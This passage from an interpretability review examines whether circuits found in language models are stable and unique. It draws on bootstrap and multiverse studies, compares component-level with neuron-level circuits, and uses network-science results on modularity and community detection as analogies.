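Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to test how much circuits change in practice. They drew a new dataset from the old one with replacement, so that some prompts occurred several times and others not at all, and ran the whole search again. They did this 100 times for each of three tasks in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and an instruction-tuned version of the Llama model. The mean Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72 percent of their edges. The Llama models were less stable than GPT-2 small.

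New datasets of the same kind gave a higher index of 0.79, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.80. This is odd because, in theory, two fresh samples should differ about as much as two bootstrap samples of the same size. The figure of 0.56 may therefore partly reflect how the researchers set up the comparison.

Changing the settings could have a much larger effect. Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations on the task of completing a span of years in the instruction-tuned Llama model. One circuit had a Jaccard index of only 0.086 with the most typical of the seven. Its configuration combined edge scores across prompts by taking the median instead of the sum, and it used corrupted values instead of means. The two circuits had 10 and 28 edges, so this index means that they shared only 3.

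Some of this gap is due to the circuits' different sizes. Even if the larger circuit had contained the smaller one, the index would have been only 10/28, or 0.36. The circuit from another configuration, which changed only the replacement value, had an index of 0.57 with the typical circuit, and the sizes imply that all 16 of its edges were among the 28. On the year task, most circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about 20 percent of prompts, but on the indirect object task all seven did so on at least 69 percent. Disagreement among such inaccurate circuits is weak evidence about whether accurate ones would agree.

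Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. This threshold is demanding, since two circuits of equal size would have to share about 89 percent of their edges to reach it, but it is achievable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average of 0.97 between repeated runs on image classification.

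They also warn that instability does not prove non-identifiability. A circuit may change because the sample is small or the approximation is poor. Better methods could fix both problems, but no improvement in the search can remove non-identifiability. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) notes that researchers have demonstrated non-identifiability in toy networks where they could list every candidate circuit. In a larger model, an unstable search could result from non-identifiability or from flaws in the method.

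Their measure also treats all edges as equally important, so it could miss a stable core of important edges if the minor ones vary. *CircuitSteer* (2026) compared circuits found in Gemma-2-2B from two samples of data. The circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The vectors calculated from these circuits to steer the model away from each behaviour were more stable, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. However, each vector is an average over many features, and averages tend to be stable, so this does not show that the most important edges are the stable ones.

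Some of the variation between circuits may reflect real differences in the model's computation, since a model can handle variants of one task in different ways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compares circuits for 136 pairs of such variants, for instance sentences with two names and sentences with three. After allowing for sampling noise, both circuits worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. Just one circuit did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7.

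An analyst who pools examples that rely on different mechanisms may not notice the difference. Researchers testing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. The circuit found on addition alone had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box questions, and the circuit found on the box questions alone had 0.12 on addition. But a single circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. This circuit was mostly a merger of the two separate ones, and only 2 percent of its edges were in neither. A faithful circuit can therefore combine two mechanisms, and the analyst's choice of prompts determines which ones.

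### Thousands of specifications

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) went further by testing combinations of seven settings. This method, called multiverse analysis, comes from psychology, where researchers use it to check whether a finding depends on arbitrary choices in the analysis. Mahale's motive is the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. A circuit is poor documentation if a second competent analyst with the same tools would reach a different conclusion.

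The study used GPT-2 small and the indirect object task. Mahale took every option from published work and registered the plan in advance. It covered seven search objectives, seven kinds of ablation, four kinds of corrupted prompt, four metrics, three thresholds, two prompt variants and five random samples of prompts. Two of the ablations do not use a corrupted prompt, so the plan came to 18,480 combinations, or specifications. One search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 each gave a circuit, and in the other 8,279 no circuit met the threshold rule.

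The circuits had little in common, with a median Jaccard index of 0.04 between pairs and a mean of 0.14. Two random circuits of 200 edges, the median size, would have an index of about 0.003, so the overlap is well above chance but far below 0.8.

Circuits that share few edges could still support the same conclusion. Mahale therefore wrote a program that turns each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file. The main version states whether the circuit lies mostly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed, which gives nine possible statements. The flip rate F is the chance that two specifications picked at random give different statements:

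F = 1 − [sum of n(n − 1) over all statements] / [N(N − 1)]

Here n is the number of specifications that give a particular statement, and N is the total number of specifications. If ten specifications split 5, 3 and 2, the sum is 20 + 6 + 2 = 28, and F = 1 − 28/90 = 0.69. If all nine statements were equally common, F would be about 0.89.

The flip rate was 73.2 percent. The most common statement, with 41.1 percent of specifications, was that the circuit is distributed and mostly in early layers. The next, with 28.5 percent, was that it is sparse and mostly in late layers. Regardless of size, the circuit was mostly in early layers in 47.9 percent of specifications and mostly in late layers in 43.6 percent. Mahale proposes that a claim is fit to file only if the most common statement accounts for at least 1 − α of the specifications, where α is the regulator's tolerance. Even with α at 0.2,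 the most lenient value in the plan, the threshold would be 80 percent.

Standardising a single setting did not come close to solving the problem:

| Setting held fixed | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |

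The sample of prompts made almost no difference. This need not conflict with the bootstrap results of Méloux and colleagues, because a coarse description of a circuit, such as whether it lies in the early or late layers, can stay the same even when individual edges change.

### The effect of circuit size

The size of a circuit is not one of the seven settings but a result of them, and it mattered more than any of them. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and removed size from the statement, the flip rate fell to 27.1 percent. With size still in the statement, it was almost the same, at 27.5 percent. The rates for each size, next to those for random sets of edges, are very uneven:

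| Edges in circuit | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

The overall figure of about 27 percent understates disagreement between circuits of the size that researchers publish. It gives every same-size pair equal weight, but more than half of these are pairs of 10-edge circuits, and over a third are pairs of 10,000-edge circuits, which never disagree. Hanna and colleagues aimed for 1 to 2 percent of the model's edges, or about 325 to 650 edges in GPT-2 small. At 500 edges, the flip rate was 43 percent.

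Size also explains why the comparison with random circuits depends on which pairs are included. Over all pairs, random circuits with the same mix of sizes as the discovered ones had a lower flip rate, at 67.7 percent, and so looked more consistent. Among same-size pairs, the discovered circuits were more consistent, with a flip rate of 27.5 percent compared with 42.3 percent for random ones. A random set of 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 heads and MLP blocks, so it always gives the same statement. Circuits this large make up 45 percent of the pool, and in the random version they all agree with one another, even when one has 1,000 edges and another has 10,000. Comparing only circuits of equal size excludes these mixed pairs and gives most of the weight to small circuits, where random edges can fall anywhere in the model. Random circuits are still more consistent between 500 and 2,000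 edges, but only because they are spread over the whole model.

### Do the circuits fail on the same prompts?

The circuits might look different but do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that this is common, and if it is true here, the flip rate only reflects which of many equivalent circuits each search happened to return. Mahale compared pairs of circuits and found that both were right or both were wrong on 60 percent of prompts.

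That figure is hard to interpret alone, because two circuits that are usually right will often match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two circuits each get 80 out of 100 prompts right. If their successes are unrelated, both should be right on about 64 prompts and both wrong on about 4, for an expected match on 68. If they match on 70, κ is (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06. If they match on 84, κ is 0.5. A κ of 1 means they succeed and fail on exactly the same prompts.

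Mahale's circuits had a κ of 0.015, so knowing where one circuit fails barely helps predict where another will. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable. This conclusion holds for their errors, but the low κ is weaker evidence that they work differently. The smallest circuits were right only 51 percent of the time, and two circuits that are close to guessing will have a κ near zero whatever they contain. The largest were right about 95 percent of the time, so their κ depends on the few prompts they get wrong and doesn't show how they handle the rest.

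Mahale also reports that the statements differed 33 percentage points more often than these right-or-wrong results did. At fixed size, however, the gap was below the 10-point threshold set in advance at six of the ten sizes, and it was negative at five of those six.

### Objections to the count

Mahale registered the plan and used only published options, which protects against the charge of choosing settings to make the method look bad, but the settings may still not be equally good. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) warned psychologists about this general problem in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*. If an analysis involves five choices between two options, and one option is better each time, only 1 of the 32 combinations is fully justified, and the other 31 can obscure its result. They recommend that researchers treat options as interchangeable only if there is a positive reason to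 think they are equivalent.

By this standard, the random sample of prompts belongs in the count, and it had almost no effect. Whether the ablation belongs is less certain, because Miller and colleagues argue that zero ablation and mean ablation test different things. The metric, the most influential setting, is doubtful for the same reason. Of the four metrics, comprehensiveness normally tests whether a circuit is necessary and another tests whether it is sufficient, and a circuit can pass one test and fail the other even when nothing has gone wrong.

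Circuits with 10 or 10,000 edges supplied 60 percent of the statements, but few researchers would publish either, because the small ones barely work and the large ones contain almost a third of the model's edges. The counts imply that every 10,000-edge circuit gave the "early and distributed" statement, and that these circuits made up two thirds of the specifications that gave it. The "late and sparse" statement comes from much smaller circuits. The two statements may contradict each other less than they seem to, because a small circuit may keep only the last steps before the answer while a large one includes everything that leads up to them. Discarding the two extreme sizes would still not make the method reliable, because the flip rate was between 34 and 58 percent at every size from 20 to 2,000 edges.

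The discarded specifications are another weakness. The threshold rule rejected only 13 of the 3,960 specifications that used comprehensiveness, but 78 percent of those that used sufficiency. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52 percent of the remaining circuits instead of 25 percent. More than three quarters of the pairs behind the 59.4 percent figure for a standardised metric use comprehensiveness, so the flip rate could be quite different if everyone had to use the logit difference.

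The flip rate would fall if the software added reasonable options it lacked, such as optimal ablation, and these mostly led to the most common statement. Their absence therefore doesn't make the rate a lower bound, contrary to Mahale's claim. The study also covers only one task in one small model. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160m but had not done so when the paper came out.

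### Would an agreed protocol help?

If different settings cause the disagreement, researchers could agree on the settings. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues is partly meant to standardize them, and it fixes the corrupted version of every prompt and the scoring formulas. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on this benchmark.

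Even so, different methods did best on the two official metrics. One metric measures how well a circuit performs the task, and a combination of four search methods scored highest on it. The other measures how closely a circuit matches the full model's behaviour, including its weaknesses, and the top entry was a method that drops edges whose effect changes sign between bootstrap samples. Both properties are reasonable to want in a circuit, so an agreed protocol would have to specify which one a claim is about.

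A fixed protocol can make results repeatable. Seth and colleagues used the same settings for all six models and got average Jaccard indices of 0.80 to 0.92 between circuits from different samples. This is higher than the 0.56 that Méloux and colleagues found, but Seth and colleagues used only three samples per circuit and compared whole heads and MLP blocks, which overlap more easily than edges because there are far fewer of them.

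But repeatable circuits need not be unique. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, Seth and colleagues compared each method's 15 top-ranked parts with 15 heads from the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. EAP-IG recovered 60 percent of the heads. Contextual decomposition recovered none, and 12 of its 15 parts were MLP blocks, yet its circuit was about as faithful. If all analysts had used just one of these methods, they would have agreed with one another and had no reason to suspect the other circuit existed.

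Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, call for shared guidelines for checking circuits and similar findings. They cite two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting accounts of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both accounts were partly right but could not be compared because the studies used different methods. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and they want researchers to keep revising the guidelines.

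Mahale's filing rule does not require picking one correct method. A company would list all the settings that a competent analyst could defend, then report how many of them lead to its claim. But the company could leave out settings that give inconvenient answers. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, note the same difficulty in social science, where researchers are free to choose which analyses to include, and recommend registering the list in advance.

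A shared protocol removes the problem for some settings and hides it for others. Some settings define the question, such as whether the circuit should include the decision to output a name. Fixing these is useful because analysts who choose them differently are studying different things. Other settings only affect how the search looks for an answer, such as whether it uses gradients or contextual decomposition. If everyone fixes these in the same way, published results will stop disagreeing, but the circuit found will still depend on the choice. It would be better to vary these settings and report which parts of the circuit remain.

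## The view that a circuit exists only at a chosen level of detail

On this view, a circuit is well defined once the analyst has fixed the nodes, their granularity and the purpose of the explanation. Before that, there is no fact about what "the circuit" is. Similarly, the number of parts in a car depends on whether a wheel counts as one part or as a rim, a tyre and five nuts, but the count is objective once that is settled.

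*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) defends a version of this view. Interpretability researchers sometimes talk of carving a network at its joints, which assumes that it has one natural decomposition whatever they want to explain, but biologists rarely assume this about organisms. A neuroscientist may treat a neuron's firing as a single step in one mechanism, then explain the firing by another mechanism, in which ion channels open and close. Neither account is more real than the other, and which is more useful depends on the researcher's goal. The paper argues that the same is true of neural networks, where the goal might be to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception.

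Network scientists have closely studied a related problem. Their most popular method for dividing a network into groups has a built-in level of detail, which most users did not knowingly choose.

### Modularity and the merge rule

The groups, called modules or communities, are supposed to have many edges inside them and few between them. The method gives every possible division of the network a score, the modularity Q, and looks for the division with the highest score. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, write it as

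Q = sum over all groups of [e_i / m − (d_i / 2m)²]

Here m is the number of edges in the network and e_i is the number inside group i. The total degree d_i is the number of edge ends attached to the group's nodes, so an edge inside the group counts twice. The first term is the share of all edges that lie inside the group. The second is the share we would expect under the null model, in which we cut every edge in half and rejoin the halves at random. Q is near 0 if the groups have no more internal edges than expected by chance, and closer to 1 if they have many more.

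Suppose the analyst merges groups i and j, which have e_ij edges between them. The merged group has e_i + e_j + e_ij internal edges and a total degree of d_i + d_j, and all other groups stay the same. Subtracting the old terms from the new one gives

change in Q = e_ij / m − d_i d_j / 2m²

So merging raises Q whenever

e_ij > d_i d_j / 2m

The right-hand side is the number of edges the null model predicts between the two groups. How densely each group is connected internally matters only through the group's total degree.

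### The ring of cliques

Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, showed that this rule can hide small groups, even ones that look obvious. They used a ring of cliques, which are sets of nodes that are all connected to one another. Good and colleagues give figures for a ring of 24 five-node cliques, with a single edge joining each clique to the next.

Each clique has 10 internal edges and two edges to its neighbours, so its total degree is 22. The whole network has 24 × 10 + 24 = 264 edges. The null model therefore predicts 22 × 22 / 528 = 0.92 edges between two neighbouring cliques. There is actually one edge, which is more than 0.92, so merging the cliques raises Q. The division into 24 separate cliques scores 0.8674, and the division into 12 merged pairs scores 0.8712. (Many other divisions score almost as well, which is a separate problem.)

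In a ring of 20 such cliques, the network has 220 edges and the null model predicts 1.1 edges between neighbours, so separate cliques score higher than merged pairs. Pairs score higher once there are more than 22 cliques. Two neighbouring cliques have the same edges whatever the size of the ring, so adding cliques on the far side can change whether the higher-scoring grouping merges them. Above 66 cliques, groups of three score higher than pairs.

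The limit depends on the whole network because the null model allows any edge end to join any other. As the network grows, the predicted number of edges between two cliques falls, but the actual number stays at one. Eventually that single edge counts as evidence that they belong together. For groups with so few outside links, Fortunato and Barthélemy put the limit at roughly √(m/2) internal edges, where m is the number of edges in the network. That is about 700 in a network with a million edges. Groups with more outside links can go undetected even when they contain up to a quarter of the network's edges.

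Good and colleagues then found a network where the limit does not apply. They kept the cliques and the total weight of each clique's outside links, but spread that weight evenly over links to all the other cliques. With 24 cliques, each link has a weight of 2/23, or 0.09, far below the 0.92 predicted by the null model, so merging cliques lowers Q. The same is true for any number of cliques above two. The limit therefore arises when the links between groups follow a different pattern from the one the null model assumes. It is not simply a minimum size, because the cliques here are no larger than before.

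Good and colleagues also point out that calling the merged pairs a mistake requires a definition of a module from outside the method. Merging the pairs gives a higher Q than keeping them separate.

### Why a resolution setting does not help

One remedy is to make the level of detail adjustable by multiplying the second term of Q by a parameter γ, so that groups merge only if e_ij > γ d_i d_j / 2m. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary modularity, and higher values reveal smaller groups. In the ring of 24 cliques, a value slightly above 1.09 separates the cliques.

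But a higher γ also splits large groups. Xiang and Hu (2011), in *Limitation of multi-resolution methods in community detection*, built a ring with six cliques of 48 nodes and twelve cliques of 6 nodes. By their formulas, the small cliques separate only when γ exceeds about 13.6, but the large ones start to break up at about 6.2, so no value finds all 18. By the time the small cliques separate, the large ones have split into 288 single nodes. When Xiang and Hu reduced the large cliques to 16 nodes, a range of γ values found every clique, so the difficulty comes from the difference in size between groups.

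Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, found the same conflict in a network with two 13-node cliques and one larger group with random internal edges. If nodes in the larger group have 100 edges on average, no resolution setting both keeps that group whole and separates the cliques once the group has more than about 230 nodes. Groups in real networks usually vary widely in size, so a single resolution will often be wrong for some of them.

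### What carries over to circuits

The proof of the resolution limit is about the modularity score Q and does not apply to circuits. The limit comes from Q's null model, which circuit-search scores don't include. Modularity methods also use edge counts to put every node into a group, while circuit searches keep some nodes or edges and discard the rest, usually based on ablation effects.

A search rule can have a built-in scale, and an analyst who applies it may miss mechanisms that don't fit that scale. For illustration, suppose that the effects of edges add up, and that a search keeps only edges with an effect of at least 0.01. If a mechanism with a total effect of 1 is spread equally over 50 edges, each edge has an effect of 0.02 and the search keeps them all. If the same total effect is spread equally over 200 edges, each has an effect of 0.005 and the search drops them all.

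Choosing finer nodes could have this result without any change to the model. The position-aware graph of GPT-2 small has about 18 edges for every edge in the standard graph. If an edge with an effect of 0.02 becomes four edges with effects of 0.005 each, the threshold that kept the original edge will delete all four. Lowering the threshold to 0.004 would bring them back, along with any unimportant edges whose estimated effects exceed 0.004 because of noise. This resembles the problem with γ, since one threshold has to suit both concentrated and diffuse mechanisms.

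The analogy has limits. Merging the cliques raises Q, so the score can't be used to detect that anything is missing, whereas deleting the 200 edges removes the entire effect, which a faithfulness test would detect. Unlike modularity, a fixed threshold also doesn't depend on the size of the network. A rule that keeps the top k edges is more like modularity, because whether it keeps an edge depends on the scores of all the others. Effects in real models also don't simply add up, since other parts can take over from an ablated one.

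### Components and neurons

Li and Subramani tested how much the level of detail matters by comparing circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks with circuits made of individual MLP neurons. They used five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the indirect object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

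Li and Subramani scored nodes with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which also multiplies the change in an activation by a gradient but calculates the gradient with modified rules. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top 10 percent of nodes as the prompt's circuit. They defined the task's circuit as the nodes found in at least half of these prompt circuits. They then measured reuse, the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.

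| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse across prompts, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse across prompts, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Mean necessity, RelP | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Mean specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Jaccard index between EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task | 0.23 | 0.16 |

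Under EAP-IG, a typical prompt's component circuit consists mostly of parts that the task's other prompts also use, while its neuron circuit is almost entirely specific to that prompt. Even 3.9 percent reuse is more than chance would give. If every prompt's circuit were a random tenth of the nodes, no node would appear in close to half of the circuits, so reuse would be zero.

To measure necessity, Li and Subramani had to allow for the fact that ablating many parts harms any model. They therefore compared each circuit with a capacity-matched control, a random set of nodes from outside the circuit with the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks:

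necessity = (accuracy without the control − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model

If a model scores 100 percent when intact, 90 percent without the control nodes and 34 percent without the circuit, necessity is 0.56. Neuron circuits passed this test on average, even though few neurons recur across prompts.

The control is less convincing for EAP-IG's component circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for addition contain all 28 MLP blocks, leaving none outside the circuit to build a matching control from. Some of the measured necessity may therefore show only that a model doesn't work without its MLP blocks.

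The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy after ablating its own circuit, minus the average drop after ablating the other tasks' circuits. For EAP-IG's component circuits, the gap was close to zero, so ablating the science-question circuit reduced accuracy on addition about as much as ablating the addition circuit did. Ablating a neuron circuit reduced accuracy far more on its own task than on others, except for the indirect object task, where accuracy didn't change.

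A likely reason for the difference is that an MLP block does many things at once. Each block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons, and two tasks can depend on the same block while using different neurons in it. Li and Subramani found that 14 of the 17 components shared by the circuits for all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B were MLP blocks. They conclude that shared components are not good evidence of a shared algorithm. This could be an objection to treating the 78 percent overlap that Merullo and colleagues reported for the indirect object and colour tasks as such evidence. But the overlap with two other tasks was much lower, and intervening on the shared heads had the predicted effects.

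Results on the indirect object task also suggest why fine-grained circuits vary so much between prompts. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features as nodes. Ablating the 256 features that most prompts shared left accuracy at 100 percent. Ablating the top features for each individual prompt reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 160,000. They infer that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. If so, the task as a whole may have no fine-grained circuit, even though each prompt has one.

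These results support the view that claims about circuits depend on the level of detail. A model largely reuses the same circuit across a task when the nodes are components, but largely does not when they are neurons, so the question of reuse has no answer until someone specifies the nodes. A pluralist could add that the two levels suit different purposes, since components are a better guide to what a task's prompts have in common and neurons are a better target for disabling one ability while sparing the rest.

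But fixing the level was not enough to produce a well-defined circuit. At both levels, EAP-IG and RelP found quite different circuits for the same task. At the component level, changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while the circuits the two methods found for the same task averaged 0.23.

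Faithfulness does not reliably identify the right level either. Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG on the indirect object task in Llama-3.2-1B and kept 70 percent of the units at each level. The component circuit and the neuron circuit both scored 1.00 when the other units were replaced with corrupted values. With zeros instead, the component circuit scored 0.35 and the neuron circuit 0.24. This is a weak test, since circuits that contain most of the model should do well at any level.

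*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes a method that searches through blocks, heads and neurons in a single optimisation. One circuit can therefore combine coarse and fine parts, so the analyst does not have to choose one level, but still decides which levels to include.

### No unique way to divide a network

Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) proved in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* that no algorithm can uniquely solve community detection. Suppose some process g built a network G from a true division T of its nodes, so that G = g(T). The analyst sees only the edges of G and has to recover T. By the theorem, more than one answer is always possible.

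The proof uses two extreme divisions. One puts all the nodes in a single group, and its process connects each pair of nodes with some fixed probability between 0 and 1. This process could produce any network, though it would rarely produce G. The other division puts each node in its own group, and its process specifies exactly how many edges run between each pair of groups, so it always produces G. Since both processes can produce G, the edges alone can't rule out either one as its origin.

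The theorem assumes that the analyst has only the edges and doesn't know g. It shows that several answers are possible, but not that they are equally plausible. Peel and colleagues also give a more natural example, a karate club with 34 members that split into two factions after a dispute. A standard statistical model of the members' social ties finds two good ways to divide them into two groups. One roughly matches the factions, and the other, which scores higher, separates leaders from followers. When the model is changed to allow for some members having more ties than others, its best division is closer to the factions.

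Their second result is a "no free lunch" theorem. Every method is equally accurate when averaged over all possible community detection problems with equal weight, so a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others. McCarthy, Chen and Ebner (2019), in *An Exact No Free Lunch Theorem for Community Detection*, found a small gap in the proof. The measure of accuracy slightly favored methods that always guess one of the two extreme divisions. This advantage is already less than 1 in 100,000 for a network of ten nodes, and they removed it by correcting for chance differently.

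The equal weighting is a more serious limitation. *No free lunch in community detection?* points out that this weighting amounts to assuming that a network and its true division are independent. The edges then contain no information about the groups, so no method does better than another. Peel and colleagues accept that one method can be best for a restricted class of problems.

Neither theorem is about circuits. An interpretability researcher knows all the model's weights and can intervene on its activations, which provides much more information than a list of edges. Trained language models are also a narrow class, so an average over all possible networks has little bearing on them. And training doesn't start from a true circuit and build a model around it, so there may be no counterpart to T. The compiled transformer that Miller and colleagues studied is an exception.

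The data do not determine what should count as a part, and this point does carry over. In *Different approaches to community detection*, Rosvall, Delvenne and colleagues (2017) distinguish four aims that lead researchers to divide networks. They may want groups with few links between them, as in the layout of electronic circuits; groups with dense links inside them; groups of nodes that connect to the rest of the network in the same way; or regions where something flowing through the network tends to stay. These aims can give different answers for the same network. If a network has two sets of nodes and every link joins a node in one set to a node in the other, a search for dense groups correctly finds none, while a search for nodes with similar connections correctly finds two groups.

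### Several valid explanations

In philosophy, explanatory pluralism is the position that understanding often requires several models, each suited to a different aim. Williams and colleagues recommend it for interpretability. They would judge a decomposition by how well it helps researchers understand causes, make predictions and intervene, rather than by whether it matches the one real structure of the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a similar pragmatic defence, that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it is useful. On this view, engineers who want to remove an unwanted behaviour can rely on a circuit that lets them do so, even if a different circuit would also have worked.

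The same level of detail can be useful for one question and misleading for another. Bayat Makou and colleagues compare coarse evaluation of circuits to causal emergence, the idea that a coarse description can capture a system's causes better than a fine one. Coarse evaluation helps someone looking for the most informative level, but it hides the differences that would show whether a circuit is unique.

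A common worry about pluralism is that analysts can excuse any result by calling it relative to a purpose. If their circuits disagree, they can say that they had different purposes, and if a circuit fails a test, they can say that it was meant for something else. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) limits such excuses by holding that an explanation should be falsifiable and faithful to the model's internal workings. A purpose can justify studying neurons instead of heads, but it doesn't excuse a failed prediction about those neurons. It is also a weak defense if the analyst states it only after seeing the results.

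Pluralism is most convincing when the different accounts fit together. Ion channels explain how a neuron fires, so the ion-channel and neuron-level accounts don't compete. Similarly, if a component circuit depends on an MLP block, a neuron-level study should find the neurons responsible for that block's contribution. If two accounts predict different results for the same ablation, at least one of them is wrong, even if they serve different purposes. Failure to connect two levels is weaker evidence against either account. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* warns that low-level explanations may be difficult or impossible to turn into higher-level ones, and notes that physicists do not generally know whether the laws of thermodynamics can be derived from particle physics.

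Disagreements at a single level are harder to reconcile with pluralism about levels. EAP-IG and RelP disagreed even when the model, the task and the nodes were the same, though this may be because one of them is less accurate. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* presents a harder case, in which many incompatible explanations meet the same criteria for the same goal. They all predict the behaviour and match the network's internal states, but they involve different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

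## The view that many circuits fit equally well

If incompatible explanations can all meet the same criteria, two careful analysts may report different circuits without either making a mistake. Network scientists ran into a similar problem with modularity.

### Near-ties between divisions of a network

The merge rule shows whether combining two groups raises the modularity Q, but not how much an unwise merger costs. Good and colleagues showed that it costs very little. Suppose a network with m edges consists of k groups of similar size, so that each has a total degree of about 2m/k. If e_ij edges run between two of them, merging the two changes Q by

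e_ij / m − (2m/k)² / 2m² = e_ij / m − 2/k²

Since e_ij cannot be negative, Q falls by at most 2/k². With 20 groups that is 0.005, and the highest possible Q is 1.

The number of possible mergers grows very fast with the number of groups, k. If the groups form a chain with one link between neighbours, an analyst can cut or keep each of the k − 1 links, which gives 2^(k−1) divisions. If every group has links to every other, the analyst can combine them in any way, and the count is the kth Bell number, the number of ways to sort k objects into groups. For 20 groups, these two extremes are 524,288 and about 52 trillion divisions.

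Some of these divisions score far below the best one, because the penalties add up, and putting the whole network in one group gives a Q of 0. But even the ring of 24 five-node cliques has thousands of near-ties. Its best division merges the cliques into 12 pairs, and splitting any one pair lowers Q by only 0.0003. Each pair can be split or kept independently, so at least 2^12 = 4,096 divisions score between 0.8674 and 0.8712.

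This means the best division gets harder to find as a network becomes more modular. Good and colleagues think it also explains why so many algorithms find high-scoring divisions, and why those algorithms disagree. An algorithm that returns the same division every time hides the other high-scoring divisions.

Near-ties matter because divisions with similar scores can differ even in their largest groups. Good and colleagues sampled high-scoring divisions of the metabolic networks of three bacteria. They give the most detail for *Treponema pallidum*, whose network has 482 nodes and 1,223 edges. When they kept the nine largest groups in each division and merged the rest into one, the average distance between divisions fell by 0.05 percent, compared with 13 percent for a randomised network in which each node kept its number of edges. The distance should have dropped sharply if the divisions had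 disagreed mainly about small groups. Almost half of it remained when they kept only the two largest groups. The other two bacteria gave similar results.

The *Treponema* divisions agreed better on the average density of their groups (1.42 edges per node, with a standard deviation of 0.22) but varied widely in group size. The Louvain method, a popular fast algorithm, found a narrower range of divisions, so its standard deviation was only 0.095, and anyone who used it alone would have underestimated the disagreement.

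### Redundant paths

These results are about Q and prove nothing about circuits, but the same counting argument applies to them. If a network has many independent choices that barely affect the score, the number of near-equal answers grows exponentially with the number of choices. Redundancy could create such choices in a circuit.

Suppose component C works as long as it receives a signal from either A or B. A greedy search such as ACDC might first try removing the edge from A. The output stays the same because B still supplies the signal, so the search deletes that edge. Removing the edge from B would now change the output, so the search keeps it. If the search had started with the edge from B, it would have kept the edge from A instead. Both circuits are faithful, and neither contains an unnecessary edge.

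With n independent pairs of this kind, there are 2^n minimal circuits, all the same size. Ten pairs give 1,024. If the behaviour also depends on 30 edges that have no substitute, all 1,024 circuits contain those 30. Two circuits that differ in half of their choices share 35 of the 45 edges that appear in either one, a Jaccard index of 0.78. Only the 30-edge core is unique in this example. An analyst could find it by comparing many circuits, much as Good and colleagues suggest combining many high-scoring divisions to find the blocks that make up those divisions.

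*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this arrangement an OR gate. In an AND gate, C needs both signals, and in an ADDER gate each signal contributes separately. As Heimersheim and Nanda also noted, noising reveals both inputs to an AND gate and denoising reveals both inputs to an OR gate. Most circuit searches use noising, and their results for OR gates vary. ACDC keeps one path, and the order of its tests determines which. Methods that train an on/off switch for every edge also keep one, which depends on the switches' starting values. EAP finds neither, because it estimates the effect of each path while the other is intact.

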